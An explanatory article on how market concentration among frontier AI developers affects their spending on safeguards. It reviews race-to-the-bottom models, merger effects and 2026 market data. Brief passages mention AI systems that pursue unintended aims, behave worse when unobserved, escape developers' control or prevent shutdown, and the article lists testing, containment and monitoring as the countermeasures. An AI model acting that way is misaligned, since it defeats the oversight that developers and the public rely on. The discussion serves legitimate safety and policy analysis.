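# Market concentration in AI development and investment in safeguards against autonomous systems

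## What market concentration and safety investment mean, and how concentrated AI development is

A small number of companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and each decides, within any legal limits, how much to spend on keeping those systems from doing harm. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether the market leads these companies to build adequate safeguards, and whether the number of companies matters. Some expect a market with few developers to be safer, because competition pushes developers to hurry. Others expect customers, courts and competition itself to reward careful developers. If the market doesn't produce adequate safeguards, the harm from an AI system that escaped its developers' control might still be limited, because the system would need people, at least for a time, to run power stations, make chips and repair machines.

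The companies in question are frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build AI models that are among the most capable of their time. The systems that cause most concern are both misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend, and autonomous, meaning they carry out long tasks without a person directing each step. A misaligned system that works alone for days can do more damage before somebody notices than one that only answers questions.

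### Concentration, market power and lead

Market concentration is the extent to which a few firms hold a market's sales or the key resources behind them. Competition authorities usually measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. Five firms with 20% each give 5 × 20² = 2,000. If two of them merge, the shares become 40, 20, 20 and 20, and the index rises to 1,600 + 3 × 400 = 2,800. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index rises both when firms disappear and when the remaining ones become more unequal in size. It is close to zero in a market of many tiny firms and reaches 10,000 under a monopoly. According to the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), American authorities generally consider a market between 1,000 and 1,800 moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 highly concentrated.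 In a highly concentrated market, they presume that a merger that adds more than 100 points, as the 800-point merger above does, is likely to enhance market power.

Market power is a firm's ability to keep prices up, or quality or effort down, without losing most of its customers. It often accompanies a large market share, but a firm with half the sales may have very little market power if customers can quickly switch to an equally good rival. Its effect on safety is ambiguous because a firm with market power can afford to spend more on safeguards but can also neglect them without losing much business.

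A developer's lead is how far its capability is ahead of the next developer's, measured in capability or in months. The concentration index does not measure this lead. Two firms that split a market evenly give an index of 5,000, but their models may be equally capable. Ten firms with equal sales give an index of 1,000, even if one of them has an unreleased model that the others will need a year to match. A developer's temptation to hurry may depend more on how close its rivals are in capability than on market shares, so formal models of AI races tend to use capability.

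### Safeguards and who pays for them

Safety investment is the money, computing power, staff and time that a developer spends on making harmful behaviour by an AI system less likely or less damaging. Before release, testers look for dangerous abilities and for signs that a model behaves worse when it appears to be unobserved, and alignment training adjusts the model towards the aims its developers intend. Containment limits what a running system can reach, for instance by cutting it off from the internet or from the passwords of other systems. People or other software monitor the system for misconduct while it works. Operators also need a way to shut the system down, which helps only if they notice the problem in time and the system cannot prevent the shutdown. Several of these safeguards use resources that a developer also needs to compete. Chips running safety tests are not available to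 train the next model, and a rival may release first while testing continues.

The basic economic reason firms may underinvest in safeguards is that some of the benefit goes to others. Economists call a cost or benefit of a firm's decision that falls on others an externality. Suppose, with invented numbers in millions of dollars, that a safeguard costs 5 and cuts the chance of a serious failure from 10% to 2%. A failure does 200 of harm, of which the firm bears 40 through lawsuits, repairs and lost business. The safeguard saves the firm 8% of 40, or 3.2, in expected losses. Since that is less than 5, a firm that considers only its own finances would not build it, even though society would gain 8% of 200, or 16. The firm would build it only if it bore at least 62.5 of the harm, because 8% of 62.5 is 5. A monopolist with the same figures would also leave the safeguard out, so competition cannot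 be the whole explanation for underinvestment.

A second firm adds a strategic problem. Suppose two developers each earn 20 before safety costs and failures, and each runs its own system with the risks just described. A failure at either firm also costs the other firm 40, because governments respond by restricting the whole industry, and the public bears the remaining 120. If both build the safeguard, each earns 20, pays 5, and expects to lose 0.8 from its own possible failure and 0.8 from its rival's, which leaves 13.4. The other cells are calculated the same way.

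| | Firm B builds the safeguard | Firm B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A builds the safeguard** | A 13.4, B 13.4 | A 10.2, B 15.2 |
| **Firm A does not** | A 15.2, B 10.2 | A 12, B 12 |

A earns 1.8 more by leaving the safeguard out, whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Neither firm building it is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no party gains by changing only its own choice. Both firms would prefer to build it and earn 13.4 each rather than 12, but neither can bring that about alone. People call this a race to the bottom, in which rivals each cut safety to keep up until all are less safe than each would prefer.

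The result is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If the two firms merged and kept running both systems, the merged company would count the harm to both, 80 per failure. Each system's safeguard would then save the company 6.4 and cost 5, so it would build both, although it would still ignore the 120 in harm to the public. If the firms stayed separate but customers moved business worth more than 1.8 to the more careful firm, each firm would build the safeguard. If the safeguard delayed a product and customers went to the faster rival, the firms would have even less reason to build it. Much of the disagreement about competition and AI safety is over which of these cases the industry most resembles.

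### The market in late 2026

Concentration differs greatly between the layers of the AI industry: chips, cloud computing, the models themselves and the applications that people use.

Chips are the most concentrated layer for which figures exist. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 policy brief from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, cites a 90% share for the American company Nvidia in the 2023 market for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most developers train and run their models. That share alone puts the index above 8,100. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), a working paper on the economics of large AI models, cites an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre GPUs, and adds that several firms further up the supply chain are close to monopolists in their own functions. These figures are now old, and they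 leave out Google's own AI chips, which are not GPUs. Sales of those chips to other data-centre operators contributed meaningfully to Google's cloud growth in the third quarter of 2026, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Nvidia's share of GPU sales therefore probably overstates its share of AI computing power.

Most developers depend on cloud companies, which rent out computing power from their data centres. The market analysts Synergy Research Group estimate that cloud revenue in the same quarter was $167.7 billion, 55% more than a year before, and that AI services made up about a third of it. They estimate Amazon's share of the market at 26%, Microsoft's at 19% and Google's at 16%. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) adds Synergy's figures for smaller suppliers: 4% each for Oracle and Alibaba,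 3% for SpaceX with its AI developer xAI, and 2% each for CoreWeave and Anthropic. Squaring and adding these shares gives an index of about 1,350, which is moderately concentrated by the American standard. The remaining small firms would add little.

On Synergy's figures, the three leaders together hold 61% of the market, down from 62% a year earlier. The OECD brief cites 74% for the top three in 2023, but the two estimates may well define the market differently, so the share may not have fallen as steeply as they suggest. The change in who sells is clearer. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX entered Synergy's top ten for the first time; 2% of the quarter's revenue is roughly $3.4 billion. The money needed to stay in the business is also rising fast. The OECD puts capital spending by the five largest American technology firms at $400 billion in 2025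 and cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026.

Model development is more crowded. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while the number of active models rose from 22 to 453. Most of these developers are not at the frontier. To identify the developers that matter to customers, the brief uses an "economic frontier" of the models that offer the best performance at a given price. Two developers had a model on it three years ago and eight do now. A model typically stays there for only a few months before a better or cheaper one displaces it. A middling model can qualify by being very cheap, so the eight developers are not necessarily all among the most capable.

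The OECD still calls the model market highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few firms dominate it. Yet quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, which would be unlikely if those firms had much market power. Korinek and Vipra also saw strong price competition in September 2024, when observers thought leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. They likened the market to Bertrand competition, the textbook case in which firms with near-identical products undercut one another until the price falls to the cost of supplying one more unit.

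Data on sales shares for models are scarce, as the OECD brief acknowledges, and the older estimates show how much the index depends on which companies are counted as one firm. For the end of 2023, Korinek and Vipra give OpenAI 39% of spending on generative AI, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%. Counted separately, these three contribute about 2,470 to the index. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor. If the two are counted as one firm, they hold 69%, and the index is above 4,800. Similarly, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, both invested in Anthropic.

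The lead is easier to observe, because users and testers compare models directly. On the public leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra used, people voted for the better of two models' answers to the same request. In September 2024, the top model, from OpenAI, had about a 52% chance of beating Google's and a 57% chance of beating the fifth-placed model, from Meta. First place had changed hands quickly that year. Anthropic held it briefly in March, and in the summer OpenAI took it back from Google within about a week. By September 2024, 14 companies had models that beat the original GPT-4, which Korinek and Vipra had described a year earlier as well ahead of all other models.

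Meta's entry on that leaderboard was an open-weight model, meaning its developer publishes the numerical parameters so that anyone can download, modify and run it. It was released 16 months after GPT-4, and its score implies that users would have preferred it to the original GPT-4 about 61% of the time. Freely available models were therefore less than a year and a half behind at that point, at least as far as ordinary users could tell from the answers. The OECD credits such models with holding down the incumbents' prices and reducing dependence on a few suppliers. They also mean that many more firms can run a capable model, with or without its safeguards, than can train one.

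There are no comparable market-share figures for applications, the products through which most people use AI. The OECD is concerned that the market for them may become concentrated later. Google and Microsoft can build AI into office software and email that customers already use. Default settings, bundling and the inconvenience of switching may then concentrate particular uses with one supplier, even while competition between the underlying models is fierce.

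### Why frontier models may become more concentrated

The argument that this crowded market will become more concentrated rests mainly on costs. Korinek and Vipra study foundation models, large models that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many uses. Such a model has a high fixed cost for the initial training, a smaller fixed cost for each adaptation, and a low variable cost for each answer. They cite $130 million for the computing power that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023, and a price of $1 per 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is probably close to its running cost. If both figures applied to one model, a developer that sold 13 million batches of 100,000 tokens would have to recover $10 of training cost on each, bringing the total cost per batch to $11. A developer that sold 1.3 billion batches would have to recover ten cents on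 each, bringing the total to $1.10. Because of this economy of scale, the smaller seller could not match the larger one's price and stay solvent. Economies of scope add to the advantage, because a single training run can serve many markets, such as code checking, holiday planning and health advice.

Fixed costs have also grown quickly. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier systems roughly tripled every year over a period of 15 years. For example, if staying at the frontier costs each developer $5 billion a year, a market that yields $30 billion a year above running costs has room for six developers. If the cost triples, the market has room for only two, unless it triples as well. Korinek and Vipra say they do not know which will rise faster. They suggest that rising costs had much to do with the 2024 deals in which larger companies in effect absorbed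 Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai.

Newcomers face other obstacles, because researchers prefer to work where the chips are and large technology companies own data that nobody else can train on. A founder with enough money can overcome these obstacles. xAI, which Elon Musk started in March 2023, had a model in the top three within 17 months. But digital platforms such as search engines and social networks also began with many entrants and heavy losses, and ended with one or two dominant firms. Korinek and Vipra think AI could follow the same path, with some differences. One person gains little from other people's use of the same chatbot, so the network effects that favoured large platforms are weaker. But a developer can use its best model to help build the next one. If that help is large, and further progress does not get harder too quickly, the leading developer pulls steadily away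 from the rest. That lead would concentrate the market, possibly quickly and without any merger for an authority to block.

*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), an earlier version of the work, discusses safety at greater length. The two economists argue that competition may push developers to skimp on safety research and release products sooner, and that a few developers are easier to monitor than many. A concentrated industry might also take more account of the risks it creates, as the merged firm does in the example above. They even allow that a responsible monopolist would be preferable to breakneck competition. But they also warn that monopoly profits could pay for faster progress towards more powerful and so riskier models, and that dominant firms could bend regulation in their favour. If much of the economy ran on one model, a single flaw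 in it would affect everything that relied on it.

These arguments are qualitative, with no estimate of how strong each effect is, and they leave open whether concentration helps or harms safety overall. Vipra and Korinek recommend keeping the market open to new entrants while holding the leading developers to safety standards, much as governments regulate electricity companies. In the 2024 paper, Korinek and Vipra are firmer about priorities. They write that making the market more competitive may conflict with making AI safe, and that if AI comes to pose serious risks, safety will have to take priority over the benefits of competition to consumers.

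## The case that fewer developers would invest more in safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) gave an earlier and more exact version of Vipra and Korinek's worry that competition leads developers to skimp on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* models a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI, in which each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Later models let developers choose how to spend their resources, or cover when a developer would release a system it expects to lose from. Most of this work supports having fewer developers, but for different reasons, and those reasons affect which mergers or subsidies would help.

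### A race in which caution costs speed

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team has a random capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score finishes first, and only its safety level affects the outcome. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

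A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity", or how much it minds losing to that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the best team is 0.2 ahead of the second. If the leader chooses a safety of s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − 0.2, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − 0.2. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is enmity. Overtaking is the better choice if s − 0.2 is more than (1 − e)s, that is, if s is more than 0.2/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses exactly 0.2/e. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up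 to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, an enmity of 1 gives a safety of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster, while an enmity of 0.5 gives a safety of 0.4. The leader's absolute capability makes no difference.

Adding teams lowers safety because it shrinks the leading team's average lead. If n teams draw their capabilities uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the best team is on average 1/(n + 1) ahead of the second. At an enmity of 1, average safety is therefore 33% with two teams and 17% with five, so the chance of disaster rises from 67% to 83%. Reducing enmity can have as large an effect as removing teams. At an enmity of 0.5, average safety is 58% with two teams and 33% with five, about the same as with two teams at an enmity of 1.

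Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can take more risks when they know more about capabilities. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, skill matters more relative to corner-cutting. Two teams with an enmity of 1 then choose full safety if neither knows any capabilities, not even its own. The chance of disaster is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if all capabilities are public, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. But with capabilities between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 0.5, two teams are safer when capabilities are public (a 42% chance of disaster) than when each knows only its own (56%).

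Later work has qualified the finding. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a model in which publishing capabilities usually lowers the risk, except in a very fierce race that a team can almost certainly win by cutting corners. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites another in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to slow down together.

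As an exception to the usual effect of team numbers, extra teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With capabilities between 0 and 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the formula gives a 3.0% chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3% with five. In this case, only teams that know they are weak take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Armstrong and colleagues regard this as a special situation, and recommend encouraging teams to merge and building trust between those that remain.

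The model somewhat overstates how careful a monopolist would be. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, so a team without rivals would always choose full safety. The lone firm in the earlier example, by contrast, left out a safeguard because it cost more than it saved the firm.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Teams in that race cannot change their capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Spending on speed makes a firm more likely to be first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe ("doom" in the paper) but delays AGI.

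A simplified race with invented numbers behaves as they describe. Suppose a firm's chance of causing a catastrophe, if it finishes first, equals the share of its resources it spends on speed. A firm that spends twice as much on speed is twice as likely to finish in any given month. A winner with a safe system gains 1 and the losers gain nothing, while every firm loses 1 in a catastrophe. The firms discount future gains and losses at 10% a year.

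Each of n identical firms then spends a share x of its resources k on speed, where x solves 1 + [(n − 1)k − 4]x − (3n − 1)kx² = 0. A firm that put everything into speed would need ten years on average to reach AGI at k = 1, and one year at k = 10. The table gives x, which is also the chance that AGI brings a catastrophe when it arrives. In the second column, the firms split total resources of 10 equally.

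| Number of firms | Fixed pool of 10, shared equally | Each firm has 1 | Each firm has 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 22.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 23.9% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 27.3% | 26.7% | 28.2% |

The second column keeps total resources the same, so it isolates the effect of splitting up the industry. A monopolist gains from speed only by getting its prize earlier, but a firm with rivals also gains by becoming more likely to win the prize before they do. This added gain is larger when rivals account for more of the race. Each firm therefore moves resources from safety to speed, and the industry becomes faster and more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find the same when they split a fixed pool of resources between more firms.

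They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. In the example, the critical size is three. With resources of 10 each, firms in a two-firm race can each expect to gain about 0.15, and firms in a five-firm race can each expect to lose about 0.13. A firm would not avoid that loss by dropping out, because its rivals could still cause a catastrophe and it would have given up its own chance of the prize. In an account of the paper from the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda gives this as the reason firms keep racing. Her co-author Bueno de Mesquita adds that such firms may support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because rules that bind everybody reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

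In the example, the critical size equals two plus the ratio of the prize to each firm's loss from a catastrophe. If each firm's loss were ten times the prize, the critical size would be 2.1, and any race between three or more firms would exceed it.

Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but they lower the risk when the number of firms is below the critical size and raise it when the number is above. With two firms, AGI is worth having on average, so when both have more resources, each has a more valuable future to protect and puts a larger share of its resources into safety. With five firms, each expects to be worse off once AGI arrives. More resources bring that closer and make losing the race worse, so each firm puts a larger share into winning. In the table, ten times the resources lower the risk from 23.9% to 21.4% with two firms, raise it from 26.7% to 28.2% with five, and leave it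 unchanged with three.

Dziuda concludes that governments should consider limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. Restricting chips could backfire in a market with few developers. She and her co-authors still see a place for a new, publicly supported project that puts safety before speed, because private firms might respond by being more careful. A private firm that convincingly committed to going slowly could also lead its rivals to slow down. Gan tries to estimate the size of these effects, but their direction is more informative.

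### When cheaper computing power makes developers safer

Jensen and colleagues also study extra resources, but in their model the effect depends on the technology. Developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Quadrupling the computing power used for performance multiplies performance by 4 to the power β. Quadrupling the computing power used for safety multiplies the odds that the system causes no disaster by 4 to the power α. These odds fall as performance rises, because a more capable system is harder to make safe. The parameter θ measures how much harder, so that doubling performance divides the odds by 2 to the power θ.

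Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and a developer buys four times as much computing power for both performance and safety. Performance doubles, and the extra safety work alone would double the odds of avoiding a disaster. If θ is 0.5, the higher performance offsets part of that gain, and the odds rise by 41%. A developer with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster would then have an 85% chance. If θ is 1.5, the odds fall by 29% and the chance drops to 74%, even though the developer has quadrupled its computing power for safety.

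Jensen and colleagues find that the threshold stays the same when developers can also change how they divide their computing power as it gets cheaper. Cheaper computing power makes two identical developers safer if θ is less than α/β, which is 1 in the example, and less safe if θ is greater. A government that wanted to tax chips for safety would therefore have to know how quickly safety gets harder as models improve, as well as how many firms are racing. The researchers acknowledge that in 2023 there was little evidence on how safety grows with computing power.

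They reach a stronger conclusion about helping just one developer. If one developer gets computing power cheaply enough and its rivals do not, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100%, because the rivals can hardly compete and the favoured developer can turn its attention to safety. A modest subsidy can make a safe outcome less likely, because the favoured developer still has to race. This is an argument for a long lead rather than for a small number of developers. It also assumes that the favoured developer cares about performance only as a means of winning. A developer that wanted the most capable system possible for its own sake might spend much of the subsidy on building it.

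If safety gets much harder to achieve as performance rises, a moderate subsidy does more good, or less harm, when it goes to the developer that is already better at producing performance, because helping a laggard catch up increases the pressure on both. When developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, it is often better to subsidise the less worried one, because it can then win without sacrificing as much safety, and its more careful rival will not give up much safety to keep up.

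Another reason to want fewer developers is that each one may add a separate risk of disaster, even if competition does not make any of them less careful. Jensen and colleagues consider one case in which only the winner can cause a disaster and another in which every developer can cause one independently. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. In the first case, the overall chance of avoiding disaster is 80% however many developers there are. In the second, it is 64% with two developers and 33% with five.

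Jensen and colleagues calculated these findings by computer for many combinations of parameters but did not prove them in general. Most of the results they present involve two developers, and their model does not let developers enter or leave the race.

### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even a very large possible disaster will not make developers hold back if it would strike all of them equally. In the paper's model, two players race to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and has a probability π of deploying a safe system worth V. With probability 1 − π, the system causes a disaster in which both players lose D. The other player pays nothing and, in the simplest case, gains nothing from a safe system.

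With a deployment cost of 10, an 80% chance of safety, a prize of 100 and a loss from ruin of 500, a player who deploys can expect 80 − 100 − 10 = −30. A player who lets its rival deploy instead can expect −100, because it bears the same 20% risk of losing 500 without a chance of the prize. Each player therefore prefers to deploy. If the loss from ruin were 1,000, the expected payoffs would be −130 and −200. Deploying first would still be better by 70, because the expected loss from ruin is the same either way.

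Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from 12.5 to 137.5. Racing players deploy as soon as the prize is worth more than I/π, or 12.5, while a player without a rival would wait until the prize reached 137.5, enough to make up for its own expected loss from ruin. Someone who counted both players' losses would wait for 262.5. If the loss from ruin doubles to 1,000, the region's upper limit rises to 262.5 and its lower limit stays the same, so players deploy at an expected loss over a wider range of prizes.

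Distrust gives each player another reason to deploy first. Suppose each believes that its own system is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. Letting the rival go first then adds an expected loss of 10% of 500, or 50, on top of the lost prize. A player with these beliefs would deploy even a worthless system, because it thinks its rival's system is more likely to cause ruin.

If the two players merged, they would count both losses and wait for a prize of 262.5. Tan expects the ruin term to cancel out with any number of players, so consolidation short of a monopoly, such as going from five developers to two, would not solve the problem.

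One objection to the argument is that it takes the race for granted. Tan compares deploying now with a rival deploying now, at the same level of risk. If the rival would also have waited, deploying would score −30 in the example and waiting would score 0, so waiting would be better. Tan replies that the race has already begun and that each player must assume the other will go ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disagrees, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that its benefits may be smaller than its supporters believe.

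### One winner, or several

In all four models so far, developers compete for one main prize. The present market does not look much like that, because eight developers share the OECD's economic frontier and runners-up also earn money. The race models are more relevant to a later stage, when a developer whose AI speeds up its own research might gain a permanent lead.

Sharing the prize would reduce the pressure to neglect safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the model of Armstrong and colleagues by having every firm pledge to donate part of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Suppose that firms pledge half, and regard a donated prize as 40% as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then falls to an effective 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, because winning and losing differ less. With capabilities between 0 and 1, average safety rises from 33%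 to 51% with two firms, and from 17% to 27% with five. In this example, five firms with the pledge are still less safe than two without it.

Tan's model gives a similar result. If the second player received about 48% of the value of a safe system, players in the example would wait until the prize reached 262.5. That share is nearly an equal split, and a court would probably struggle to enforce it against a company that had just gained a decisive advantage. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this problem for their own pledge.

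The most direct challenge to the case for fewer developers comes from one of its proponents. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), written before Polborn and two colleagues published their model of the AGI race, finds that the race is most dangerous with two developers and becomes safer with each additional one. In this model, every developer ends up with a usable technology and chooses how few restrictions to put on it. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the competition for the prize, but if any developer goes beyond an unknown limit, everybody suffers.

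If winning is worth a tenth of what a developer would lose in a catastrophe, and being stronger helps moderately in winning, Polborn's formula gives a 6.7% chance of catastrophe with two developers, 4.5% with five and 2.6% with ten. If strength is ten times as decisive, the chances are 42%, 32% and 21%. In a crowded field, a developer that loosens its restrictions slightly is unlikely to win because of it, but it would still lose everything in a catastrophe. A single developer would take no risk, since it would win anyway.

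The result needs some favourable conditions. Polborn's percentages are for the safest equilibrium. There is always another in which all developers are as reckless as possible, because one developer's restraint achieves nothing if the others show none. He also assumes a single limit for all developers, so five who choose the same restrictions are no more likely to cross it than one. If each ran a separate risk at the levels above, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 13% with two developers and 21% with five, and the advantage of the crowded field would disappear. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the failures of different AI systems have a common cause. Developers that use similar methods might all fail for the same reason, but a mistake in one company's security would be specific to that company.

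### Other assumptions behind the case

Every model described here assumes some trade-off between safety and speed or strength. Jensen and colleagues allow for exceptions by letting θ be low or even negative. Their example is the self-driving car, which customers are unlikely to buy unless it performs well and drives safely. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety work on AI is hard to separate from improving the product, so fierce competition should lead firms to prevent many types of accident. The article gives less reason for hope about catastrophic risks, and cites reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. The case for fewer developers is thus strongest for dangers that customers do not notice when they choose a product.

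The argument is also strongest for disasters that harm all developers equally. If a failure mainly hurts the company responsible, through lawsuits or lost customers, the harm no longer cancels out. Tan shows this by adding a penalty that only the deploying player pays if its system proves unsafe. In the example, a penalty of 100 raises the prize at which players deploy from 12.5 to 37.5. The penalty would have to be 1,000, twice each player's loss from ruin, to make them wait as long as somebody who counted both players' losses. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much money as security against a global catastrophe, but a smaller penalty would still delay deployment, and a realistic one could be enough for disasters that society survives.

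These models largely omit people outside the industry. Even Tan's benchmark includes only the two players' losses. If the public would also suffer, the right level of caution is higher than any of the thresholds above, and a merged developer would fall short of it too.

Finally, the benefit of having fewer developers depends on what happens to the resources of those that disappear. In the fixed-pool calculation, going from five firms to two lowers the risk from 27.3% to 22.1% because the remaining firms take over the others' resources. If three firms closed and their chips and researchers went to other industries, the risk would fall only to 23.2%, so most of the benefit would remain in that example. For industries below the critical size, though, the resources are worth keeping, so Dziuda would combine consolidation with support.

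A merger can also shorten the lead, even though it raises market concentration. Suppose three developers in Armstrong and colleagues' race model have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and enmity is 1. The leader is 0.3 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it buys the second developer and gains no capability, it will be 0.4 ahead of its remaining rival and choose a safety level of 0.4. But if the two laggards merge instead and reach a capability of 0.8, the leader's lead and safety level both fall to 0.1.

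## How much the number of developers matters in one calibrated model

The race models above indicate whether another developer raises or lowers the risk, but most of their numbers are invented. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan fits a race model to a published scenario of how advanced AI might arrive, though nobody has measured the model's most important inputs. In the main version, the chance of a catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. It would be 6% if a common rule made all the developers work at the pace that is best for them as a group.

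### How the race works

The race covers a "takeoff period", which begins when an AI system can automate the engineering side of machine learning and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer's computing power doubles every six months. The developer divides it among serving customers, capability research that makes models stronger, and safety research. Gan fixes the safety share at 5%. Each developer chooses its capability research share once, at the start, and uses the rest to serve customers.

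The takeoff period lasts 18 months at full speed, meaning that half of all computing power goes to capability research. Better AI models speed up research, so the second half of the progress takes only about three months. Extra computing power has diminishing returns, so a developer that cuts its research share to 25% finishes only about four months later.

The catastrophe is a loss of control over AI, and its hazard rises with capability. At full speed, half of the hazard comes from having a powerful model in use and builds up month by month. The other half comes from training stronger models whose properties are still unknown, and it depends on how far capability advances, regardless of how long that takes. Safety research reduces both parts by adding to a stock of knowledge that also protects later models. A year of research at the 5% share cuts the hazard at any later level of capability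 to 36% of what it would have been.

Slower development gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new model, but it also keeps existing models in use for longer. With these inputs, the gain in knowledge outweighs the longer exposure to existing models. If developers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only lengthen that exposure, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

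A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all of them have at stake. If no catastrophe occurs, every developer keeps a basic value, and one of them also wins a prize worth three times that value. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning but does not guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a developer that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with one third of the time if all three are level.

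### When a developer accepts another month of delay

Gan defines the "value of a month" as the amount by which one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard, which is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff period. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. If the value of a month is 8.3%, a further month of delay by all developers lowers cumulative hazard by 0.083, which reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

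Suppose three developers are tied in a race, and one considers finishing a month later. Each contributes a third of the total hazard, so its delay saves only a third of the value of a month. Receiving the payoff later reduces its expected value by 0.25%. The developer's chance of winning the prize also falls by about 1.7 percentage points. The prize is worth three times the basic value, so the developer's expected payoff, which is the basic value plus a one-third chance of the prize, is twice the basic value. The lower chance of winning therefore reduces the expected payoff by 2.5%, bringing the total loss to 2.75%. The developer will accept the delay only if the value of a month is at least three times that loss, which is 8.25%, or 8.3% in the paper's rounding.

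In general, a racing developer accepts the delay if the value of a month is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of developers and r is the monthly discount rate. The parameter κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers have at stake. With three developers, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, which is again 8.25%.

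Under a common rule, all developers finish together, so a delay doesn't change anyone's odds. It also saves the full value of a month, because every developer's hazard falls. The developers would therefore want the delay whenever a month is worth at least r, or 0.25%. As development slows, each further month of delay reduces the hazard by less. Racing developers stop slowing down at a research share of 50%, while under a common rule they would continue down to 0.06%.

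The common rule maximises the combined payoff of the developers and, like the benchmarks in the earlier models, leaves out the public's losses.

### Adding and removing developers

Gan adds developers without taking computing power from those already in the race, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also divide a fixed pool of computing power among the developers. In the main version, the number of developers doesn't change the total hazard at a given research share. The table gives the results, with the five-developer threshold calculated from the formula above.

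| | Threshold (% a month) | Research share | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three developers | 8.3 | 50% | 18.0 | 75% |
| Four developers | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Five developers | 12.5 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Each extra rival raises the threshold because a developer counts a smaller fraction of the total hazard and has one more competitor to take the prize from. The risk levels off at four developers only because they have no more computing power to move into research. They reserve 5% for safety and put the other 95% into research, which leaves none for customers.

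With one developer, the formula gives a threshold of r, the same as under the common rule. A merger from two developers to one would therefore lower the risk by about 47 points, compared with 22 for a merger from three to two. Tan's model also implies that the main gain comes from ending the rivalry altogether.

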